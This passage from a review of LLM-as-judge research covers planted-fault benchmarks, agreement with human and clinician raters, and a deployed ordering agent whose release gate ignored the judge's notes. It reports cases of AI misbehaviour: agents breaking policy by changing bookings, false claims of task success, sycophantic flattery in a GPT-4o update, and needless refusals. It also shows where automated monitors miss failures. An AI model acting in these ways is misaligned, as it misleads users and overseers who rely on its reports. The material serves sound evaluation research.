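Before training, the small model detected 26–32% of violations. Afterwards it detected 87–89%, more than GPT-5 in all three subjects, although it was right on slightly fewer compliant turns. It did almost as well on healthcare and insurance, which weren't in its training examples, so it hadn't simply memorised the airline's rules.

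The small model beat both GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size from the same family, which detected 41–58% of these violations. General ability is therefore probably not the main limit on detecting them. The small model apparently had enough ability but needed to learn what to look for.

General ability still helped. Without any such training, Gemini 3 Pro detected more violations than the trained model in every subject. But size alone was a poor guide to ability. The untrained Qwen3-32B detected more than the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the slightly smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B detected 70–78% of violations, well above all four.

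The same process generated the trained model's training examples and the test dialogues, so the model may have succeeded by learning what planted violations tend to look like, rather than how to recognize violations in general. It may also have learned the benchmark's own conventions, such as how to label a case like the wheelchair claim. Good results on healthcare and insurance don't rule this out, because Yang and colleagues planted those violations in the same way. Testing the model on mistakes that real agents made without altered instructions would help to show whether it can recognize violations in general.

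### Finding one flaw in a pair of conversations

Before CompliBench, researchers had built other tests around replies that look better than they are. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, which contains 419 pairs of replies to single instructions. In each pair, one reply follows the instruction and the other doesn't, but the one that doesn't often has a more polished tone or format. To produce many of these bad replies, the researchers had a stronger model write a polished answer to a similar but different instruction.

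LLMBar had no conversations longer than one exchange. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, extended the idea to conversations of several turns about a document, which could be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical article or a company's annual report. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and one of them has a single flaw in one of the assistant's replies. There are seven kinds of flaw:

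- contradicting an earlier reply
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled structure
- inventing an answer that isn't in the document
- forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing to answer a question that the document does answer.

The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw, so it gets none for preferring the right conversation for the wrong reason. In a three-turn conversation, random guessing would succeed once in 42 attempts.

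Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one sentence that differs. They also put the assistant under the same kind of pressure in both. For example, if the assistant invents an answer in the bad conversation, the user in the good one also asks something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits it doesn't know.

One example of evasion comes from a dialogue about the 2010 annual report of Monsanto, an agricultural company. The user asked the assistant to connect the company's seed and herbicide businesses through the risks they faced. The flawed reply mentioned competition, intellectual property, the herbicide Roundup and the share of sales from abroad, but didn't explain how any of these could hurt the two businesses. For instance, it left out that farmers can save seed instead of buying more, and that makers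 of generic herbicide can push down prices.

Of 21 judges, 13 got this item completely right. All 21 named evasion as the flaw, but seven put it in the wrong turn, four preferred the wrong conversation, and some did both. GPT-5.5, which wrote the conversations and was the second-best judge overall, was one of the four that preferred the wrong conversation. It identified an evasive reply in the good conversation instead. The lowest-ranked judge, gpt-oss-20b, got everything right. However, weak judges tended to call almost any flaw evasion, so naming the right flaw here is poor evidence of understanding.

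Tang and colleagues rated judges and pairs across the whole benchmark on one scale, much like chess ratings. A judge has an even chance of judging a pair correctly when their ratings are equal, and ten-to-one odds when its rating is 400 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,510 and gpt-oss-20b had 762.

Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest flaws to judge, with a median rating of 849. The hardest were failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant, at 1,525, and muddled structure, at 1,475. By the rating formula, Opus 4.7 would get a typical needless refusal completely right about 98% of the time, but a typical failure to clarify only about 48% of the time. A judge can check an invented answer against the document, but to recognise a failure to clarify, it has to notice that the user could have meant something else.

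Part of that difficulty may come from disputed labels, since people, too, can disagree about whether a question was ambiguous enough to need a clarifying question. When Tang and colleagues reviewed 120 pairs, they rejected 17 as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and 11 of those were failures to clarify. They also removed the hardest 5% of pairs, where they had found bad labels to be most common, and 23 of those 34 pairs were failures to clarify.

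To clean the data, Tang and colleagues dropped every pair on which all the judges failed, because such pairs don't help to rank judges and are often mislabelled. But this would also remove any flaw that no judge can detect, which is the kind a developer would most want to know about.

In a smaller test, judges scored single conversations from 1 to 10, as many developers do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversations more than four points lower than the good ones on average. For the three weakest judges the gap was less than one point, so a developer who set a pass mark would have trouble separating good conversations from flawed ones.

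Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than the results with the trained Qwen judge imply. They tried four revised prompts on Opus 4.7, with hints about easily confused flaws and instructions to compare alternatives, and none raised it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. They concluded that the model's capability was limited in a way that prompting couldn't fix, but they also suspected that it was reasoning too little before deciding. Opus 4.7 used an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two studies are compatible if training can teach a judge something that a longer prompt can't.

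### What planted faults cannot show

Planted faults can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers decide how many to plant. CompliBench has 3.7 violations per dialogue because Yang and colleagues altered nearly a third of each workflow. In RankJudge, the mix of flaws partly reflects which ones were easy to plant. The final set contains 140 needless refusals but only 30 muddled replies, because most replies meant to be muddled were too clear to count.

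How far a developer can trust a flag also depends on the share of items that are faulty. In Mohammadi's test, 300 of the 400 runs were faulty, and about 85% of the flags raised by the judge that saw only the request and final reply were on faulty runs. If 5% of runs were faulty and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its flags would be on faulty runs.

Natural failures may also be harder or easier to detect than planted ones, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two in code that describes computer chips. Twelve models reviewing the same designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had introduced while writing the code, and 9 of 504 bugs that researchers had planted by making one small change. *RTLReviewBench* suggests that the real bugs were harder to spot because they sat in code that a model had generated to look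 right, whereas a swapped symbol stands out.

*DataTrace* (2026) found the reverse for faults in systems that process data. GPT-5 located the cause of 70% of real faults, compared with 43% of planted ones. But only ten of the faults were real, and most of those were of a different kind from the planted ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether planted faults are harder to locate in general.

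Filtering can make planted faults harder to detect than natural ones. In LLMBar, GPT-4 with a simple prompt picked the right reply in 93.5% of the pairs that Zeng and colleagues took from existing collections and cleaned up. They built other pairs to mislead judges and, for the most part, kept only those that ChatGPT usually got wrong. GPT-4 picked the right reply in 73.1% of these. The filter put ChatGPT at a particular disadvantage when they later tested it as a judge. CompliBench's filter could similarly disadvantage models that resemble the judge it used.

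A judge's ranking can also depend on which model plants the faults. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 generate the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh place to third as a judge and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed. A model may be better at finding evasion or muddle written the way it would write them itself. If so, a developer who uses one model both to plant faults and to judge them will overestimate how well it judges.

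*Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting false statements by language models, divides errors into natural ones, invented ones, and an intermediate group in which researchers set up conditions that make a model err. CompliBench is close to the intermediate group because a model wrote the faulty replies under instructions that made it break the rules. An agent with the correct guidelines might fail in other ways, such as by losing track of something the customer said ten messages earlier. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that the judge in a live ordering system caught fewer problems the more turns they spanned.

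Researchers can also have people check a judge's criticisms of real runs. In *Counsel* (2026), people rated the criticisms that LLM judges made of agents doing coding and customer-service tasks. They marked each criticism as correct, as right about where the error was but poorly reasoned, or as something the judge shouldn't have flagged. Such ratings show how many of a judge's criticisms are justified, but they can't measure the share of failures the judge catches.

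## Comparisons with human raters and experts

When researchers plant a fault in a reply, they decide in advance what counts as a failure. To learn whether judges detect the failures that matter to people in ordinary replies, researchers compare the judges' grades with human grades of the same replies. Agreement between judges and people ranges from chance level to about that of a typical human rater, depending heavily on the task.

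### What clinicians found missing

If a chatbot describes a medicine's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, the patient can't tell that anything is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice such omissions in chatbots' answers to medical questions.

The study used two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench. MedExpert has 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models. Clinicians listed what each of the 540 answers left out and how much harm each omission could do. An answer counted as incomplete if the potential harm from any omission was worse than mild, and 34% did. HealthBench is a larger benchmark, from which the study took 1,281 questions with one answer each. Clinicians had written criteria for a complete answer to each question, and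 GPT-4.1 checked the answers against them. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of its criteria, and 77% did.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, which has extra medical training. They used three rubrics: a three-point scale for the importance of any missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist specific to each question. Some prompts also included examples with clinicians' verdicts and an instruction to search for gaps.

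The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge and rubric | HealthBench: incomplete answers flagged | HealthBench: AUC | MedExpert: incomplete answers flagged | MedExpert: AUC |
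|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, three-point | 4% | 0.53 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Llama, five-point | 27% | 0.65 | 17% | 0.50 |
| Llama, five-point with examples | 68% | 0.64 | 75% | 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM, five-point | 11% | 0.53 | 5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 68% | 0.66 | 93% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point with examples | 84% | 0.62 | 97% | 0.55 |

The share of incomplete answers that judges flagged varied widely, but the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.66 throughout the main comparison. The examples mostly made judges flag more answers, whether complete or not. On HealthBench, they raised Llama's failure recall on the five-point scale from 27% to 68%, but the published figures imply that its false alarm rate also rose, from about 9% to about 47%. With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only 34% of its flags were right, the same as the share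 of incomplete answers in the whole dataset.

If clinicians had used a judge to choose which answers to check, they would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had chosen answers at random.

The HealthBench labels may be unreliable. The standard may be too strict, since 77% of the answers that the benchmark's makers supplied as "ideal" fail it, and GPT-4.1 may have applied the criteria wrongly in some cases. Such mistakes can't explain the results on MedExpert, where clinicians assessed the answers directly and the best AUC was only 0.56.

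The judges scored far higher, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93, when they received the clinicians' HealthBench criteria as a checklist. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklist to produce the labels. Still, it suggests that models largely agree with one another about whether an answer meets a stated criterion. The judges' main difficulty may therefore have been working out what the patient needed to know.

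### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also flag an incomplete answer for the wrong reason. In one case, a clinician and a judge both rated advice about lifting weights during pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge rated the advice incomplete because it didn't list signs that the user should stop exercising, or conditions that make lifting unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. If the answer were rewritten to include those lists, it would still lack the clinician's warning.

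When the judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%. Some accidental agreement is inevitable, since a judge that flagged HealthBench answers for imaginary faults would still match the label 77% of the time.

The judges' other errors suggest why the reasons differed. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of false alarms concerned information that clinicians considered optional because the answer had already dealt safely with the main question. In 49% to 77% of misses, the judge's explanation did not identify the omission that the clinician had found. The judges seem to have compared answers with a general standard of thorough medical advice, whereas clinicians looked for omissions that could harm the particular patient.

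Examples helped judges notice omissions but not assess their importance. On the three-point scale, examples reduced the share of misses in which the judge hadn't noticed the omission from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, sorted all these explanations into categories, so the percentages reflect an LLM's judgments. The low AUC doesn't depend on that sorting.

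### Faults in everyday conversation

Judges miss faults that most readers would notice, as well as ones that few users could spot, such as a missing medical warning. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) collected 600 conversations in six languages between chatbots and models playing users. Language professionals marked which of eight faults each conversation contained, and six language-model judges did the same under the same guidelines.

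In one conversation, a user who has read about the decline of organised religion asks for recent data on global trends. The chatbot calls the trend interesting and asks whether the user has seen any numbers. The user calls the decline disheartening and asks about the reasons for it. The chatbot remarks that many people are looking for deeper meaning and suggests exploring other forms of spirituality. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, with the rationale that it had "addressed the user's questions". The human score was 3.5, with a note that the chatbot hadn't answered the question.

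In a test by Mendonça and colleagues, language-model judges came close to human performance on false statements, unintelligible text and repetition. They did much worse on lack of empathy and lack of common sense, where even the best judge had an F1 score below 0.4. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge finds most of the faults and most of its flags are right. People also agreed less with one another about empathy than about factual errors, but they still outperformed the judges. The researchers had used GPT-4.1 to find conversations with faults, so the test probably contains too many of the faults that a model can detect.

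Conversations among several people may be even harder to judge. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues tested judges on social dialogue among speakers with distinct personalities and open-ended aims. The judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed little agreement with people, with a kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17. If there were two equally common verdicts, the judges would have matched people on about 56% to 58% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

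Samanta and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one element at a time, to find the cause. They found that the judges could detect a conversation that had drifted far off topic, but preferred lines in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. As an invented example, suppose three friends arrive at a restaurant and learn that nobody has booked a table. One of them might naturally say "Don't look at me", but a judge with this preference would choose a line that sounds like an assistant, such as "I understand this is frustrating, so let's consider our options".

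Such a preference would also favour many replies that follow the instructions but fail the user, such as the one to the stranded traveller, because they tend to sound like good service. Samanta and colleagues warn against using these judges to improve dialogue systems. *Style Outweighs Substance* found a similar problem outside social dialogue. Judges' preferences between models did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

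Criteria drawn from Grice's work have not solved the problem. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge on 50 samples of everyday dialogue, after extensive work on its prompt. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for style. With so few samples, the true correlation for intention could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the judge could be almost useless or moderately good.

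*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used far more data, with expert ratings of over 30,000 turns in long dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Single judges were again unreliable. Combining several judges and other signals improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30%. If that gain is relative, a correlation of 0.30 would rise to 0.39.

### Marking down a correct inference

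Some judges penalise replies that infer more than a speaker literally said, even when the inference is right. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models stated in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express in each excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every sentence on several measures, including faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Three people rated the same 60 sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

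In one excerpt, the interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added something the interviewer hadn't explicitly stated.

The judge scored sentences higher than people did when they matched the speaker's topic but didn't explain the remark. One speaker mentioned professional development only to change the subject, and a model wrote that the speaker was discussing professional development. The judge gave this 5 for correctness, while people gave it 2.44. In another excerpt, someone said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and the interpretation was that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5 for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22. The quoted words don't mention extensive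 experience, so the judge apparently rewarded the matching topic and missed the unsupported claim.

These errors have different causes. The evaluation service defined faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information. A judge that applies this definition strictly has some reason to mark down "astonished", whereas people rated how well the sentence captured the speaker's meaning. The rubric could explain the low score even if the judge understood the remark, but it can't explain why the judge accepted the claim about extensive experience.

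The coherence score was almost useless for individual sentences, because 59 of the 60 got full marks. The judge did better at ranking models, and put the same two at the bottom as people did. Han, Shin and colleagues suggest using judges to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because the overall rankings correlated at 0.60 across only five models, which could easily happen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the bottom two, also often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to detect.

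### Where judges and people agree

Judges have done considerably better in some dialogue studies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used an exercise that trains people to negotiate. At each of 23 points in the conversation, participants chose between a line by a human author and one by a version of Llama 3 trained on similar exercises. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same background on the scenario and made each choice 50 times.

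The share of people who preferred Llama's line ranged from 5% at one point to 68% at another. This share had a correlation of 0.66 with how often Gemini, the judge, chose Llama's line, so its choices often reflected where Llama's writing was weak and where it was good.

The judge was less reliable when it rated lines one at a time. Without examples, its scores for overall quality correlated with people's at 0.63 for the human author's lines, but not at all for Llama's. After the judge saw six lines with human ratings, its ranking of Llama's lines correlated with people's at 0.63. The examples came from the same conversation, so a developer might need new human ratings for every scenario to get the same benefit. The human scores were averages over many people, which are easier to predict than one person's opinion.

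In the broadest comparison, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. They measured agreement with people using kappa for categorical verdicts and a rank correlation for graded scores, where 1 means that the judge and people put the items in the same order. Where several people had rated each item, they also measured how well one person's ratings matched the group's combined ratings.

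| What the rater assesses | Measure | GPT-4o and the group | One person and the group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of the next line in a telephone call | Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot replies in Topical Chat | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
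| Chatbot replies in Persona Chat | Rank correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations in DICES-990 | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the group about as well as one person did on summaries and better than one person did on recipes. On chatbot replies, its correlation with the group was less than half that of a single person. On safety, its kappa was negative, meaning it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which can lead models to refuse or explain instead of giving a verdict.

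### What separates the easy tasks from the hard ones

Language-model judges tend to agree with people when the material in the prompt largely determines the verdict, as when they check whether a summary contradicts its source or whether each step of a calculation is right. GPT-4o's scores for mathematical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. Judging whether a chatbot's reply is engaging, or whether it meets a patient's need, requires knowing what matters to people in that situation. Correlations for engagingness were low for every model tested.

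Disagreement among people explains only some of the difference between tasks. On Persona Chat, individual raters agreed with the group reasonably well but GPT-4o did not, so the raters shared a standard that GPT-4o failed to apply.

Agreement also falls when a bad reply looks good. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on ordinary pairs from LLMBar to 0.58 on pairs designed to mislead the judge. The kappa of a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, fell from 0.54 to 0.06. A judge's average agreement on ordinary replies will therefore overstate how well it handles misleading ones.

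On graded scores, every model in JUDGE-BENCH agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative. The datasets with expert raters also covered different tasks, which could account for some of the gap. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. LLM judges' assessments often diverged from those of the official examining committee. None of the models passed the practical part, in which candidates write a legal judgment.

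Judges in JUDGE-BENCH also agreed with people more closely about human writing than about model text. That comparison has the same weakness, but Lu, Jeuring and Gatt found the gap within a single conversation when they gave their judge no examples. This is a problem for developers because the replies they want to grade all come from models. One possible reason for the gap is that models' replies are uniformly fluent, so a judge that relies on fluency can't tell them apart.

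### How reliable the human labels are

Low agreement with people can reflect inconsistency among the raters rather than errors by the judge. In the study of teachers' interviews, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, so about half of the variation reflected differences between the sentences and the rest came from the raters. Averaging three people's ratings raised the reliability to between 0.74 and 0.78.

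If the raters' errors are random, the highest correlation a perfect judge can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Here that limit would be about 0.7 with one person's ratings and 0.87 with the average of three. For the limit to be 0.34, the correlation Claude Opus 4.5 achieved, the reliability would have to be about 0.12.

Label errors distort measured failure recall most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, and a reviewer mislabels 5% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then labels 140 replies as bad, of which 95 are bad and 45 are good. A perfect judge flags exactly the 100 bad replies, but only 95 of these are among the reviewer's 140. Its measured failure recall is therefore 95/140, or 68%, even though it caught every bad reply. If three such reviewers make independent errors and the majority label is used, about 0.7% of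 the replies are mislabeled, and the judge's measured recall rises to about 94%.

Raters can correct some errors by discussing their choices before they vote. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% afterwards on the preferences they felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. On the 92 clearest pairs, the best model chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models tested scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce.

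Voting and discussion don't correct a bias that all the raters share. In an earlier paper also called *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate scores on different qualities, including accuracy, significantly improved the LLMs' evaluations but not the crowd workers'.

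High agreement can therefore mean that people and judges are making the same mistake, as Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge. In the airline example, if neither the human rater nor the judge had the booking record, both would probably pass the reply about updating the app, even though the traveller would miss the flight.

### When a disagreement is the judge's miss

If a judge passes a reply but someone else identifies a specific failure in it, and other qualified people check and confirm that failure, the disagreement is good evidence of a miss. The miss is the judge model's error only if its prompt contained the relevant facts and a criterion that covered the failure.

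The conversation about religion meets most of these conditions. Gemini had the whole conversation and the same guidelines as the human raters, and anyone can check that the chatbot never supplied the data. The low score for "astonished", however, is a false alarm. The judge rejected a good interpretation with some support from its rubric, so the developer should first change the definition of faithfulness.

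When a judge flags a medical answer for the wrong reason, whether the flag is useful depends on what the developer does with it. It is still useful if it sends the answer to a clinician. But if a program uses the judge's explanation to rewrite the answer, the judge has missed the failure, because the new version will still lack the warning about falling weights.

In other cases, qualified people with the same facts still disagree after discussing a reply. A developer who labels such a reply a pass or a fail will count some reasonable verdicts as errors. Reporting these cases separately keeps readers from mistaking them for failures the judge should have caught.

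## What a deployed ordering agent's judge missed

Even when a judge recognises a failure, the software around it may discard the finding. *Catching One in Five* (June 2026), by Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei, examines how this happened with a food-ordering agent that their company, Lumivate, had deployed.

The agent takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. It searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions, and it should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The study used the version for a Singapore coffee brand, which serves customers in English and Mandarin. A program generated the conversations. For each one, it chose a situation, such as a cancellation, a large group order or a strict diet, then a language and a length of five to nine customer messages.

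### The judge, the gate and the human review

An LLM judge scored each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It explained each score and could add a note about a suspected bug. Any failure went into a ledger, and cases that recurred became permanent tests.

Only a separate release gate could block a release. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule that a program could check.

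An analyst read the full conversations and the agent's calls to its software tools to find out what had gone wrong. The analyst counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred across several conversations, situations or languages.

| Conversations reviewed | Found by the review | Caught automatically | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 | 9 recurring problems | 2 (22%) | 6–55% |
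| 100, including those 31 | 23 defects | 0 (0%) | 0–14% |

The title's "one in five" also reflects a rough estimate of 18% across all batches. The two rows of the table probably measure different things. The Lumivate researchers credit the gate with both catches in the first row, but the gate failed none of the 100 conversations, which include those 31, so the catches probably came from the judge's ledger.

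The researchers also say the 23 defects were confirmed in "the ledger", their usual name for the record of the judge's low scores. If they mean the same ledger, the judge had already given low scores to at least some of the faulty conversations, and only the gate had passed them.

After some fixes, a later review of 160 new conversations found 147 suspected defects. A verifier assigned to refute them confirmed 85, including some old problems that had returned without the gate detecting them. This review brought the total of recurring problems to 30. The researchers describe the process as "human-in-the-loop" and the verifier as "prompted", so language models may have done part of the reviewing.

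### Failures that no single reply reveals

The researchers give three causes for the misses, and the first is that the judge focused on single turns. Some failures are visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic or a reply in Vietnamese to a customer writing in English. Failures that spanned several turns included items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered, and a handover to staff that continued after the customer had said "nevermind".

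The researchers rate the judge's ability to catch the turn-local examples as medium and the cross-turn examples as low to almost none. They don't give counts for these ratings. They also rate its ability to catch a wrong price as low, although the error appears in a single reply, because the judge would have to compare the price with the cart.

In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, then says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". The agent's replies aren't published, so suppose the cart contains a latte and the agent answers, "Your order is confirmed, see you soon!"

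To handle this safely, the agent has to keep track of what is in the cart, recognise that a latte contains milk, and connect that with the allergy the customer just mentioned. It could then point out the latte and offer oat milk before placing the order. The customer may have meant that they accepted the risk or that the latte was for someone else, or they may not have realised that anything in the cart contained dairy.

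If the judge's input is only the last reply, it contains just a friendly confirmation. Adding the customer's last message supplies the allergy but not the latte. The same reply to the same message would have been fine if the cart had contained only black coffee. No judge can distinguish these cases without the earlier turn or a record of the cart.

When Mohammadi's judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 planted faults that had left the final reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs.

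It is unclear how far missing context explains the misses at Lumivate. The researchers say in one place that the judge scored the transcript and in another that it scored the final reply of a turn. The judge wrote many notes about carts and confirmations, which suggests it had at least some of the context it needed.

Seeing the whole conversation isn't always enough either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on simulated airline and retail customer service. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the company's policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations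 the agent had handled correctly.

A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had made a change when none was expected. It took the expected outcome from the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed service wouldn't have.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used the same benchmark to study false successes, where an agent appears to have completed a task but hasn't. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, the strongest judge found 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging at random. A small conventional classifier found 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms.

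### A rubric without the right categories

The second cause was the rubric. The Lumivate researchers sorted the 30 recurring problems by type and compared them with the judge's three criteria.

| Type of problem | Recurring problems | Matching criterion |
|---|---:|---|
| Keeping track of the cart, quantities and earlier proposals | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Intent, in part |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
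| Guardrails, such as confirming before ordering | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as returning from a handover | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

Half of the problems had no matching criterion. The judge could still describe them in its suspected-bug notes, which it wrote for 125 of the 220 conversations in one collection. According to a keyword search, 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge recorded 113 of these 114 under brand voice, so a developer looking through the ledger for serious ordering errors would find them listed as problems of tone. The label was also nearly useless for sorting problems, since 121 of the 125 conversations with notes received it.

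Judges can do much better when the rubric names the failure. In *Echoing* (2025), a judge looked for conversations between AI agents in which one had slipped into the other's role. It found 95.1% of the cases that people had identified, and 86.7% of its flags were correct. But this was one well-defined failure, and an ordering agent can go wrong in many ways.

Even with a named criterion, a judge's verdict may not reflect what it can recognise in a reply. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge of replies from mental-health chatbots. Of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline, the model judged that 55 still needed one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

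### A gate that never read the scores

The third cause at Lumivate was that the gate didn't use the judge's scores or notes. None of the 125 conversations with suspected-bug notes failed the gate. In an earlier collection of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote notes.

The confidence interval of 0–14% is therefore misleading, because it treats the 23 defects as a sample for estimating how often the gate catches such problems. The gate could respond only to a crash, a missing reply or a broken fixed rule, so reviewing more conversations with other kinds of defect would only have added more defects that the gate missed. The Rogan–Gladen correction could not have recovered the true failure rate either, because the gate flagged nothing.

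The company had other tests that could block changes to the agent's software. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe 238 test cases for separate parts of the same agent, most of which run in seconds without a language model. They disabled one part at a time to see whether the tests would reveal it. In six of the seven experiments, the overall pass rate fell by less than six percentage points, while the pass rate for the disabled part fell by 25 to 91 points. The suite included six tests of an allergen blocklist but none of memory. It reports such gaps as uncovered rather than as passes.

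People can also notice a problem without stopping a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

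Software can also lose evidence before it reaches the judge. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a program that prepared records of AI agents' work for grading. The program left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review appeared blank, but its automated checks still passed. When the record ended at the step under review, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps without the tool calls and 20 with them restored.

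GPT-5.6 Terra gave no such sign that something was missing. Without the calls, it flagged 22 of the 30 faulty steps, but also 15 of the 30 correct ones. With the calls restored, it flagged 19 faulty steps and 9 correct ones. A developer who measured only the share of faulty steps it flagged might have thought the judge worked better with incomplete records.

### How much the judge really noticed

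The Lumivate researchers conclude that the judge often detected the defects, but the rubric and gate then lost the information. The system's records provide strong, direct evidence that the gate did not use the judge's notes. There is weaker evidence that the notes were right, because nobody compared them one by one with human labels.

Another part of the study suggests that many notes were false alarms. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. Together they found defects in 16 conversations, or 20%, whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, at most about a third of the notes could have been on conversations where either annotator found a defect.

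The annotators probably missed some defects, so the judge may have been right more often than this suggests. But connecting its notes to the gate would have failed 125 of 220 conversations, perhaps most of them wrongly. Lumivate would first need to know which notes were correct.

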